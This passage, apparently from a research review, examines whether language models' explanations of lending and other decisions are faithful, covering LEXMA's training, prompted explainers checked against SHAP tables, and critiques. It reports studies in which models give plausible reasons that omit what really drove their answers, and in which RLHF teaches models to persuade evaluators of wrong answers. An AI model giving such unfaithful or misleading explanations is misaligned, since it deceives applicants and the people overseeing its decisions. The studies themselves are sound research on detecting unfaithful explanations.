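These models were following prompts, and nobody had trained them to explain before answering. The measure may also have put explaining first at a disadvantage, because Siegel and colleagues found that correlations of this kind favour short explanations, and step-by-step reasoning tends to be long. Another possible cause is that reasoning first makes the answers less stable. When the researchers ran images through the editing software without deleting anything, one model's answers shifted by 0.079 on average if it reasoned first and by 0.035 if it answered first. The experiment shows that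 explaining first does not guarantee a more accurate explanation, but it does not show that a lender's model should decide first.

### How LEXMA learns to decide and explain

Cheng and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, and public records of US mortgage applications from 2024. They used a template to turn each record, with its 41 inputs, into a short description. For an application *x*, the model generates a reasoning trace *c*, an explanation *e* and a decision *ŷ*, in that order:

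$$c \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x), \qquad e \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, c), \qquad \hat{y} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, c, e)$$

Here π is the model, and everything to the right of a bar is text the model can use at that point. The reader gets the explanation and the decision but not the reasoning trace, which is long and repetitive.

Training began with supervised fine-tuning on 30,000 applications. Human-written explanations would have cost too much, so the researchers had GPT-5 make each decision and explain it. When GPT-5's decision differed from the lender's, they told it the decision was wrong and asked it to work out why and try again. Without this second attempt, the examples would have covered mostly easy cases.

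There are only two possible decisions, though, so telling GPT-5 that its decision was wrong revealed the right one. The prompt also instructed it to write the new explanation as if this were its first evaluation. When GPT-5 wrote for loan officers, its decisions differed from the lender's on more than a third of the test applications. If the rate was similar on the training applications, roughly a third of the explanations that LEXMA learned to imitate were justifications GPT-5 wrote after it had been given the answer.

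Next, the researchers used GRPO on 15,000 other applications to train the adapter that handles decisions. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if its decision matched the lender's and 0 otherwise. LEXMA's version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. This difference applies to the whole attempt, so when an attempt's reward is above average, training makes its reasoning and explanation more likely along with its decision. The prompts alternated between writing for a loan officer and writing for an applicant, to discourage the model from changing its decision to suit the reader.

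This training made the letters to applicants harder to read and less polite. The researchers therefore trained a second adapter for tone on another 1,000 applications, keeping the decision adapter switched on but unchanged. The reward for an explanation *e* was the sum of two scores:

$$r_{\text{read}}(e) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } FK(e) \le 8\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\quad r_{\text{polite}}(e) = \min\bigl(1,\, 4\,d(e)\bigr)$$

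*FK* is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, an estimate of the years of US schooling a reader needs. The standard formula is

$$FK = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

In the politeness score, *d* is the share of the text made up of polite expressions such as "please" and "thank you". A letter scores 0.4 if these expressions make up 10% of its text, and 1 if they make up 25% or more.

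The readability and politeness scores don't depend on whether the explanation is true. The faithful letter to the invented applicant reads at about a grade 6 level, and the one that wrongly gives income as the reason reads at about grade 7, so both earn the full readability reward. Adding "thank you for applying" to either letter could raise its politeness score.

All three stages took about 38 hours on two graphics cards. Loan officers receive explanations from the model with only the decision adapter on, and applicants receive them from the model with both adapters on.

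### How accurate the decisions are

The table shows how often each model agreed with the lender on applications kept out of the training.

| | Prompt for loan officers | Prompt for applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned Qwen3-4B | 62.7% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 67.9% |
| LEXMA after supervised fine-tuning | 75.7% | 71.7% |
| LEXMA after training on decisions | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| LEXMA after training on tone | 85.1% | 82.5% |
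| XGBoost | 87.5% | 87.5% |

LEXMA was more accurate than its untuned version, by about 22 percentage points when writing for loan officers and about 19 when writing for applicants. It also beat GPT-5, a much larger model. But lenders had approved about 75% of the applications, so a program that approved everyone would also have beaten GPT-5. LEXMA had trained on tens of thousands of past decisions, while GPT-5 and the untuned model were given none. Cheng and colleagues also had LEXMA always choose the most likely next word, while the other two models chose with some randomness, which may have made those two less accurate.

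XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, is the more demanding comparison because it also learned from past decisions. It made about 30 fewer errors per 1,000 applications than LEXMA did when writing for loan officers. A lender that chooses LEXMA gives up some accuracy, which makes sense only if LEXMA explains its decisions better than a separate explainer would explain XGBoost's. The researchers did not compare these explanations. They also did not train a version of LEXMA that decides first, so they could not measure how much explaining first contributes.

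### What the ratings measured

Three loan professionals, each with at least 14 years' experience, compared explanations from the tuned and untuned models for ten applications each. They preferred the tuned model's explanation in 24 of 30 comparisons. On a five-point scale, their average rating for how well the explanation conveyed the reasons for the decision rose from 2.4 for the untuned model to 3.6 for the tuned one. Their average rating for how appropriate the decision was rose from 2.2 to 3.9, the largest of the three improvements they recorded.

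The two explanations often came with different decisions, and the untuned model's decisions were more often wrong. An expert may have marked down a clear explanation because the decision was wrong. Suppose an expert always picked the explanation with the correct decision, and chose at random when both decisions were right or both were wrong. At the accuracies in the table, this expert would prefer the tuned model in about 18 of 30 comparisons without considering the quality of the explanations. The tuned model won more comparisons than that, but 30 comparisons are too few to tell how much better its explanations were.

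In a larger survey, members of the public read letters to applicants and chose the one they would rather receive. They preferred the tuned model's letter in 418 of 536 comparisons (78%). They also rated it higher on all seven questions. The two largest differences were in satisfaction (4.45 versus 3.69) and in whether the advice was concrete and doable (4.05 versus 3.44).

The models' decisions complicate this result further, because people generally prefer to be approved. The published figures imply that the untuned model approved about 59% of the test applications and the tuned model about 88%. If the applications in the survey were similar, someone who always chose an approval over a refusal, and otherwise chose at random, would have picked the tuned model about 65% of the time. The remaining 13 points suggest that people also liked something else about the letters.

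The politeness ratings also suggest that people were responding to more than the wording. The tuned and untuned models had the same average score on the automatic politeness measure, 0.223, but people rated the tuned model's letters as more polite (4.59 compared with 4.12). Perhaps a letter seems more polite when it contains good news.

A fairer survey would have compared letters that announce the same decision. It could also have included letters from GPT-5, which the raters never saw. Even then, it would have measured only how plausible people found the explanations.

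### Training for tone changed the decisions

Cheng and colleagues report that the tone adapter left the decisions essentially unchanged, citing a drop of only 1.5 points in accuracy with the applicant prompt and an F1 score that stayed at 0.893. F1 combines *precision*, the share of applications approved by the model that the lender had also approved, with *recall*, the share of applications approved by the lender that the model also approved. F1 stayed the same because precision fell from 0.898 to 0.830 while recall rose from 0.889 to 0.967.

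These figures imply roughly the following decisions for every 1,000 applications.

| | Before tone training | After tone training |
|---|---|---|
| Model and lender both approve | 671 | 730 |
| Model approves, lender refused | 76 | 150 |
| Model refuses, lender approved | 84 | 25 |
| Model and lender both refuse | 169 | 95 |

The model's approval rate rose from about 75% to about 88%, and the number of people it approved whom the lender had refused nearly doubled. The F1 score did not show this, partly because it ignores cases that both the model and the lender refused.

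As a result, the loan officer and the applicant can receive different decisions about the same application. The version of LEXMA that writes for loan officers approves about 74% of applications. So for at least 13 in every 100 applicants, the officer would read a recommendation to refuse while the applicant received an approval letter. A lender could prevent this by settling the decision first and having the model write a matching letter, but the letter would then be an explanation after the fact, which LEXMA was supposed to avoid.

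Cheng and colleagues do not investigate why the decisions changed. The reward took no account of whether a decision was correct, and it may be easier to write a simple, polite letter when approving someone. The tone adapter also stays on while the model writes its decision, so it could affect the decision directly. However, the adapter made little difference to decisions when the model wrote for loan officers, so the new wording of the letters may be the cause, although the adapter might have learned to approve more people only when the prompt asks for a letter to an applicant. Switching the adapter off between the letter and the decision would help to distinguish these two explanations.

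If the wording was the cause, LEXMA's decisions depend on its explanations, as its designers intended. But they would then depend on tone as well as content, and a letter's friendliness should not affect an applicant's chance of getting a mortgage.

### Why rewarding correct decisions is not enough

Cheng and colleagues argue that rewarding correct decisions selects explanations that support them, because the explanation comes before the decision. This can work if the explanation affects the decision. Suppose the model decides correctly in 90% of attempts where it discusses an applicant's debts and in 70% of attempts where it discusses income. Training would then favour explanations about debts.

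But the model can also decide directly from the file, regardless of its explanation. Suppose it makes eight attempts at the invented application that the lender refused. Six end in refusal and get a reward of 1, and two end in approval and get 0. The average is 0.75, so each refusal gets an adjustment of +0.25 and each approval gets −0.75. If the model attributes three of the refusals to the applicant's debts and three to income, all six get the same +0.25, so the reward does not distinguish the true reason from the false one.

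Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether this kind of training makes models depend on their reasoning. They trained small language models on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. They then cut the reasoning short at each point and measured how likely the model was to give the same final answer. For reasoning of *T* tokens, their measure is

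$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} JS\bigl(p_k,\, p_T\bigr)$$

where *p_k* is the probability of the final answer after the first *k* tokens, *p_T* is its probability after all of them, and *JS* measures how far apart the two probabilities are. A score near zero means that the answer was about as likely at the start of the reasoning as at the end, so the model had in effect already decided.

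In the main experiment, the score fell during training on 19 of the 40 puzzles, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. Where the reasoning had little effect on the answer and was too vague for another model to work from, models trained without reasoning became about as accurate. The score rose reliably only on puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In LEXMA, rewarding correct decisions raised accuracy by 9 to 12 points. Mortgage decisions differ from puzzles, but a model can achieve a modest gain like this without making much use of its reasoning.

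Yu and colleagues got better results when they first fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by a stronger one. On eight puzzles where the score had been close to zero, 64 examples raised it to about 0.4 by the end of training. LEXMA's supervised examples contained short explanations but no reasoning traces, so they may not have had the same effect. *Why2Speak* (2026) also reports that neither rewarding accuracy nor adding a reward for faithfulness measurably changed faithfulness, although Yu and colleagues had more success with faithfulness rewards.

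LEXMA's explanations may still be mostly true. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that language models' explanations of their own answers help people predict the models' behavior. Siegel and colleagues suggest this may be because a capable model may well use the natural solution when a task has only one, and then the explanation that people find plausible will also be the true one. In lending, for example, high debt is a sensible reason to refuse an applicant and also a good predictor that a lender will do so.

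The harder cases are those in which the model relies on a factor that would be awkward to disclose. Cheng and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and sex from the mortgage data, but one of their example files still includes the percentage of minority residents in the applicant's neighbourhood. If past refusals were more common in certain neighbourhoods, using that percentage could make the model more accurate. The reward would then encourage the model to use it but give it no incentive to mention this in the explanation.

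The researchers did not test whether LEXMA's explanations match what drove its decisions. Their results cover accuracy, tone and people's ratings, and the appendix contains only the prompts for GPT-5's second attempts. They instead reviewed individual cases and concluded that the tuned model's reasons are grounded in the evidence that produced the decision.

The LEXMA paper's main example is an Ohio borrower with an income of $42,000 who applied for a $205,000 loan to refinance a home. The untuned model approved the loan. LEXMA, the tuned model, refused it, as the lender had, and explained that the income was too low under guidelines on debt-to-income ratios. But the file lists this borrower's ratio as "not applicable". Under the reporting rule for the data, CFPB's *§ 1003.4 Compilation of reportable data* (the CFPB is the US consumer finance regulator), lenders should use that entry when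 they decided without relying on the ratio. The lender therefore probably refused for a different reason than the one LEXMA gave.

The explanation could still be faithful to LEXMA's own decision, since LEXMA may have refused the loan because of the low income. Or it may have learned that lenders often refuse applications with no ratio on file, and then written a more conventional reason. Running the model again with a higher income, and then with the original income and an ordinary ratio, would help show whether it had relied on the income or the missing ratio.

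## The case for prompting a general model

LEXMA and the fine-tuned explainers all depend on training data, and good explanations are expensive to collect. Some researchers think the training is unnecessary. A capable general model can already read a table and write clear prose, so in their view a lender only has to put the attributions in the prompt, with instructions and perhaps a few sample letters. The lender can then change the letters by editing the prompt and switch to a better model when one comes out.

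*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a bank system that already works this way. Its decision model uses 280 features to look for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. For each suspicious customer, the language model's prompt contains the ten features with the largest attributions, each with its value and direction. The prompt also includes an instruction to name the features behind every warning sign. Fraud experts periodically rate the results.

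### Telling a story from a table

Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) presented an early version of the idea, XAIstories, in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*. They give GPT-4 a description of the dataset, an explanation of how SHAP works, the decision model's prediction, whether it was correct, and a table of every feature's value and attribution. They then ask for a plausible, fluent story about why the model could have made this prediction. The story must focus on the largest attributions, end with a summary and have no more than eight sentences.

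Sixty-six members of the public found the stories convincing in 93.2% of cases, but they had not seen the SHAP values, so they could judge only whether a story was plausible. Thirty-six data scientists who had seen the values found the stories convincing in 77.8% of cases, and some objected that the stories went beyond the facts. GPT-4 made mistakes in the paper's loan example. It wrote that the applicant lived in their own house, although the table lists them as renting, and it called savings of less than 100 Deutsche Marks "significant".

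The researchers also tested comprehension with 68 people and a credit-scoring model. After reading a story, 83.8% correctly picked the best one-sentence summary of the model's reasons, compared with 33.8% after seeing a SHAP chart. Stories also helped people predict how changes to two features would affect the decision (64.7% against 48.5%). But when people made the lending decision themselves, 44.1% agreed with the model in both conditions.

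### Setting the style with samples

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between two prompted copies of GPT-4o. One of them, the Narrator, writes the explanation. It receives each feature's name, value and SHAP contribution, a note on how to read them, and a sentence on what the decision model predicts. The user also writes three to five sample explanations in the style they want. Without samples, the Narrator wrote that a house's living area had raised its predicted price by 16,382.07 "units". The researchers wanted it to write that the relatively large living space had added about $16,000.

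The Grader scores the result for accuracy, completeness and how closely its style matches the samples, and a formula scores its length. Zytek and colleagues suggest showing readers the ordinary chart whenever an explanation scores too low. On 50 test explanations, the Grader's accuracy scores matched people's judgements 96% of the time. But the researchers had revised its prompt using the same 50 explanations, so the match would probably be lower on new ones.

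The samples improved the style but reduced accuracy. All scores below are out of 4.

| Samples in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Style | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
| One handwritten | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 |
| Five handwritten | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 |
| One handwritten, three generated | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 |

For the last row, GPT-4o wrote extra samples, and the researchers kept only those that the Grader scored as fully accurate, complete and in the right style. This seems to recover most of the lost accuracy, but the paper's separate figures for each dataset, under its two best settings, average only about 3.2. The extra samples may have helped less than it appears from the table.

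Some of the lost accuracy came from a limitation of the Grader. On one dataset about malware in PDF files, every explanation in those two settings scored zero for accuracy. Zytek and colleagues suspect that the samples led the Narrator to use words like "larger", which the Grader could not check because it had no averages to compare with. Supplying the averages, as Van den Bulck and colleagues later did in their prompt, should solve this.

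Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni (2024), in *LLMs for XAI*, scored GPT-3.5's explanations 1.21 out of 2 for correctness and GPT-4's 1.79, and argued that high-stakes decisions would require a consistent 2. These scores are now mostly of historical interest because the models are old. By 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely got a direction of influence wrong in Van den Bulck and colleagues' experiment. Supporters of prompting can point out that nobody had to collect new explanations for training to get this improvement.

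### Checking a letter against the table

To measure errors like these without asking people to read every text, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, had a second language model extract the claims from each explanation. For every feature mentioned, it records the rank of importance that the text implies, the direction of influence (the sign), and the feature's value if the text gives one. A simple program then compares these entries with the SHAP table. For each kind of entry, the score is

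$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{j \in E} \mathbf{1}\left[x_j = x_j^*\right]$$

where *E* is the set of features for which the model found an entry, *x_j* is the entry, and *x_j\** is the correct one. The term in the sum is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise.

In the invented loan case, the debt ratio has the largest attribution (−0.25), followed by the short credit history (−0.10) and income (+0.05). Four possible letters would score as follows.

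| Letter | Rank accuracy | Sign accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Debts mainly, then credit history; income helped | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Credit history mainly, then debts; income helped | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| Debts only | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Income too low | 0/1 | 0/1 |

Swapping two features counts as two rank errors, so rank accuracy can understate the quality of the text. None of the letters gives a number for any feature, so value accuracy cannot be calculated.

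The letter that mentions only debts gets full marks because the formula ignores omissions. This could be a legal problem in the US, where, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains, a lender using a credit-scoring system must disclose every factor that was a principal reason for a refusal, and may cite only factors the system actually scored. One way to detect omissions is to calculate what share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, belongs to the features mentioned. The letter about debts would cover 0.25 of 0.40, or 62.5%. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system for explaining clinical predictions, reports coverage of 94% for its prompted explanations.

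The extraction seems fairly reliable. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues generated 60 explanations from tables with shuffled attributions, and GPT-4o's extractions exposed errors in all of them. Of 60 explanations the researchers wrote, the check flagged eight, seven of which did contain a mistake or an ambiguity. But shuffling a table usually produces several errors, and a single wrong sign may be harder to catch.

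The researchers then used the check to compare prompts. A short prompt contained all the data but little guidance, while a longer one told the model to convey each feature's rank and sign. Across four language models, sign accuracy was 77% to 92% with the short prompt and 96% to 99% with the long one. The researchers' own explanations scored about 97%, so careful instructions were enough for general models to match people on this task.

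These results come from real attribution tables, most of which make sense to a reader. When the researchers reversed the signs and order of the attributions, 15% to 31% of the signs in the explanations still matched the original ones. The models had in effect corrected the table, for example when the reversed version implied that scoring goals hurts a football team's chance of an award. Van den Bulck and colleagues later saw the same tendency with unaltered tables.

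### Which choices matter

A lender that relies on prompting still has to choose a language model, a prompting strategy and an attribution method. *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) compared options for each by generating 660 explanations of weekly electricity use forecasts for one French household.

They varied four things:

- **The forecasting model:** XGBoost, a random forest, a small neural network, or SARIMAX, a traditional statistical model.
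- **The attributions:** SHAP, LIME (which fits a simple model to the decision model's behaviour around one case), or none.
- **The language model:** Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1.
- **The prompting strategy:** eight options, from plain instructions to repeated self-criticism.

SARIMAX had no attributions, which leaves ten combinations of forecasting model and attributions. DeepSeek-R1 was not tested with two strategies that ask for step-by-step reasoning, because it already reasons that way, which leaves 22 combinations of language model and strategy. Explaining forecasts for three weeks therefore gives 3 × 10 × 22 = 660 explanations.

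GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The table shows the share of the variation in ratings associated with each choice (omega-squared). A dash means the researchers found no significant effect.

| | Accuracy | Relevance to lay readers | Relevance to experts | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Prompting strategy | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
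| Forecasting model (without SARIMAX) | – | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Attributions | – | – | 0.02 | – |

The choice of language model affected the ratings most. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.66, GPT-4o 4.29 and Llama-3-8B 3.90. The size of this effect depends on how different the models are, however, and DeepSeek-R1 has more than 80 times as many weights as Llama-3-8B. The ratings may also have been biased towards models related to the judges, since DeepSeek-R1 rated its own explanations and GPT-4 rated those of its successor, GPT-4o, while no judge was related to Llama.

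Elaborate prompting brought little benefit. The best strategy, which generates seven drafts and merges them, averaged 4.44, while plain instructions averaged 4.35 and used about a seventh as many tokens. Adding four worked examples lowered accuracy from 4.70 to 4.33, which fits the results from Explingo. Which strategy worked best also depended heavily on the language model, so a lender would need to retest its prompt whenever it switched models.

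Lukassen and colleagues' averages do not establish their additional conclusion that asking for step-by-step reasoning makes explanations worse. The step-by-step results exclude DeepSeek-R1, the highest-scoring model, while the results for the other strategies include it. The other two models averaged about 4.10 across all strategies and 4.17 when the researchers simply added an instruction to think step by step.

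Surprisingly, the attributions barely affected the ratings. Explanations averaged 4.28 with SHAP or LIME and 4.24 with neither. This does not show that a lender can leave attributions out, because the judges were told to check only the information in the prompt and not to penalise anything missing from it. An explanation written without attributions could therefore score well for accuracy even if its account of why the forecasting model produced its forecast was a guess.

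The experiment covered a single household and included no fine-tuned models. It also did not test whether anyone made better decisions, a question Lukassen and colleagues examined in a later study.

### Rewriting instead of training

Even a good model with a good prompt makes occasional mistakes. A program can find many of them by comparing the text with the table, then send the text back for correction. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* tested how well this works without any training.

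Yifan He and David Martens started with 100 explanations of predictions from five datasets, including German loan applications. An older DeepSeek model had written them, and the researchers chose them as the worst of four batches to leave room for improvement. Each explanation covered four features. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked and rewrote the explanations, the number with at least one error in rank, sign or value fell from 30 to 6 after one rewrite and to 3 after two. When five language models extracted the claims and voted on the result, only one faulty explanation remained.

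The best kind of feedback depended on the model. The table shows how many of the 100 explanations the check still flagged after two rewrites, without voting.

| Model | Told which entries were wrong | Also told how to correct them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 5 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 13 |

The two strongest models could find the correct entries in the original prompt themselves, while the others did much better with specific corrections. Claude's higher figure in the last column is partly due to false alarms. He and Martens read the explanations that the check still flagged and found some arguably correct. If a text calls one feature's influence "slight" and another's "minor", a careful reader cannot tell which ranks higher.

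Rewriting also corrected some errors where the language model's explanation had followed common sense instead of the table. In one case, a student's lack of family support had counted in favour of passing in the decision model, but the first draft described it as a disadvantage. The researchers found no remaining errors of this kind in Claude's final drafts and one in DeepSeek's.

Adding feedback on how to make the text flow left 25 to 28 of Claude's 100 explanations with errors, almost as many as at the start. One suggestion was to group the favourable factors together, which changed their apparent order of importance. As with LEXMA's training for tone, improving the style made the content worse. Allowing up to ten rounds of checking instead of three made little difference for most models. Explaining eight features instead of four was harder, and GPT-5's final rank accuracy fell from 97%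 to 83%.

The experiment used the same check to guide the rewriting and to measure its success, which is a weakness. The researchers reviewed the explanations the check flagged but not those it passed, so a rewrite that passed without fixing the error would have counted as a success. A fresh check by people who had not seen the feedback would give a better estimate. Still, most of the errors were simple mismatches with a table, and fixing them did not require examples of good explanations.

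### Errors that a perfect match would miss

An explanation can match the table exactly and still contain claims that the table does not support. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues prompt the language model to suggest why each feature might have had its effect. For the refused applicant, it might write that people with high debts often struggle to keep up with payments. This may be true, but an attribution does not show that the decision model learned it, and checking rank, sign and value does not test the claim.

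The researchers tried using perplexity to catch unreasonable additions. When they edited 47 such statements to make them less sensible, perplexity rose for all but five. But perplexity did not rise consistently in full explanations written from the reversed tables, probably because the language models had written plausible justifications for even absurd attributions. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) warns of a related mistake, treating an attribution as evidence of cause and effect.

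Supporters of prompting must also concede that the text can be no more faithful than the attributions behind it. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues say they assume the SHAP table is correct, but SHAP can get even the direction of an effect wrong. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested attributions for 116 features inside a language model by changing those features directly. The size of the attributions correlated only modestly with the size of the effects (0.26 and 0.28 in two versions of the test), and their signs had no reliable relationship with the direction of the effects. Features inside a language model are very different from entries in a loan file, so SHAP may do better on credit models. If it does not, a letter that accurately reports a wrong table could still break the US rules on refusal notices.

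## The case against relying on generated explanations

An applicant who receives a refusal letter can rarely check it against the model that scored the application. Some researchers conclude that lenders should not rely on generated explanations for such decisions, whether they fine-tune the explainer or only prompt it. The argument has four steps:

1. Readers cannot observe how the decision model worked, so they judge an explanation by its plausibility.
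2. Training on reasons that people wrote, or on people's ratings of explanations, therefore rewards plausibility.
3. A plausible explanation may be unfaithful.
4. So this training can make false explanations more convincing.

Agarwal and colleagues similarly argue that language models learn to give plausible explanations from a huge range of human writing and then from human feedback, while nobody has a reliable way to make those explanations faithful. They accept that some uses need faithfulness more than others. A doctor who trusts an unfaithful explanation of a diagnosis, for example, may give the wrong treatment.

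Even if every step of the argument is correct, it shows only that training can have this effect, and how much a lender should worry depends on how often that happens.

### How readers judge an explanation

*Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, by Feustel, Rach and colleagues, compared template-based answers to questions about loan and diabetes predictions with answers from an OpenAI language model given the same information. Nine AI experts and eleven laypeople rated the answers from 1 to 5.

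| | Template | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness, experts | 4.54 | 3.82 |
| Factual correctness, laypeople | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Factual correctness of answers about SHAP, experts | 4.55 | 2.35 |
| Factual correctness of answers about SHAP, laypeople | 3.91 | 3.29 |

The experts found the language model clearly less accurate, while the laypeople saw no significant difference. Laypeople preferred the language model's answers even on SHAP, where its errors were worst.

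The experts' ratings are also the best objection to the claim that readers judge explanations by plausibility, because the experts knew enough to notice the errors. But they also had the correct information in front of them. A loan officer with the attribution table can check an explanation in a similar way, while an applicant who has only a letter can't.

The study was small, and raters within each group barely agreed about factual correctness. Some template answers were also clumsily written, which may have lowered laypeople's ratings of them.

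### What an explainer learns from loan officers' notes

Suppose a lender fine-tunes an explainer on notes in which loan officers gave reasons for past refusals. The officers cited income in 80% of the notes and debts in the other 20%, whatever the decision model had relied on. At the word that names the reason, supervised fine-tuning tries to reduce the average loss

$$L = -\sum_r q_r \ln p_r$$

where *q_r* is the share of notes that give reason *r*, and *p_r* is the probability that the explainer assigns to it. The table compares two explainers on refusals that the debt ratio decided.

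| | Probability of "income" | Probability of "debts" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer that copies the notes | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Explainer that names the true cause | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.86 |

Training therefore pushes the explainer away from the true cause. If the lender has it always write the most likely word, it will cite income in every letter, although the officers cited it in only four out of five notes. The applicant whose debt ratio lowered the score by 0.25 will get the letter about income too. Putting the attribution table in the prompt would not help much, because the notes did not follow the table and the explainer would have learned to ignore it.

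The lender could avoid this by having officers write each note from the attribution table, so that the explainer would learn to base its explanations on the table. Burton and colleagues checked descriptions of this kind against the charts, then trained on them.

When a model explains its own decisions, nobody can write a set of correct explanations in advance and reuse it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that the true reasons depend on what that particular model does, which changes during training.

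Training on ratings has a similar problem. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) notes that a human judge or reward model has only the generated text, so it cannot assess whether the text is faithful to the decision. A lender could give the judge more information, such as the attribution table, or replace the judge with a reward that depends on whether the explanation is true.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested a reward of that second kind. With an imperfect reward, models learned to persuade human evaluators even when the answers were wrong. Rewarding only correct answers had fewer side effects. On programming tasks, the evaluators became more confident, and their confidence was better justified. On reading questions, however, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure". Like LEXMA's reward for decisions, this reward did not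 depend on the explanations.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that language models could give convincing reasons for an answer while leaving out what had decided it. In one test, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct option was always "(A)". The models then tended to choose "(A)" on new questions, even when it was wrong. In another test, the prompt suggested a wrong answer, and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' explanations almost never mentioned either influence.

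Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about whether the footballer David Silva could plausibly have taken a throw-in. The model picked option B, "plausible", and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the researchers swapped the options, the model still picked B, which now meant "implausible", and explained that midfielders do not usually take throws.

Later models did better on tests with planted cues, but not consistently. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that models trained to reason at length described the cues much more reliably than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites earlier tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

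*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations without planted cues, which a lender might say never appear in loan applications. It changed ordinary facts in the question instead. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the sexes and left everything else the same, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never sex.

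To measure this across many questions, Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They collected 50 answers to each version. The effect of a concept *C* is the average change in the distribution of answers *Y*:

$$CE(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}'|}\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}'} D_{KL}\bigl(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\bigr)$$

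Here *x* is the original question, *c* is the concept's original value, 𝒞′ is the set of alternative values *c′*, and *D_KL* measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The researchers then measured how often the explanations implied that each concept mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two sets of figures, which ranges from −1 to 1.

For the refused loan applicant, the figures might look like this:

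| Fact in the file | Effect on the decision | Mentions by an explainer trained on the notes | Mentions by a faithful explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 0.30 | 20% | 95% |
| Credit history | 0.05 | 10% | 60% |
| Income | 0.01 | 90% | 10% |
| **Faithfulness score** | | **−0.51** | **0.88** |

Matton and colleagues tested three models on two sets of 30 questions. One set was designed to reveal social bias, and the other came from medical licensing exams. The brackets show 90% intervals.

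| | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals are too wide to rank the models, but individual cases show what the explanations left out. One medical question described a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. The patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32). Claude's explanations never mentioned it, but they always mentioned the vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

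Sometimes the cause that an explanation left out was probably a safety measure. In one example, the researchers asked whether a rich man or a low-income man was incompetent. All three models nearly always answered that they could not tell, and the two GPT models explained that the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, the GPT models often said that the man who had asked for help was incompetent. Both versions were equally ambiguous, so the mention of wealth must have contributed to the GPT models' refusal to choose.

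GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes when rewriting questions, and the method can fail when concepts depend on one another. In lending, for example, a large change to an applicant's income could make the rest of the file unrealistic.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) used a simpler test on 150 medical exam questions. Six models answered each question and listed the clinical concepts behind the answer. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer.

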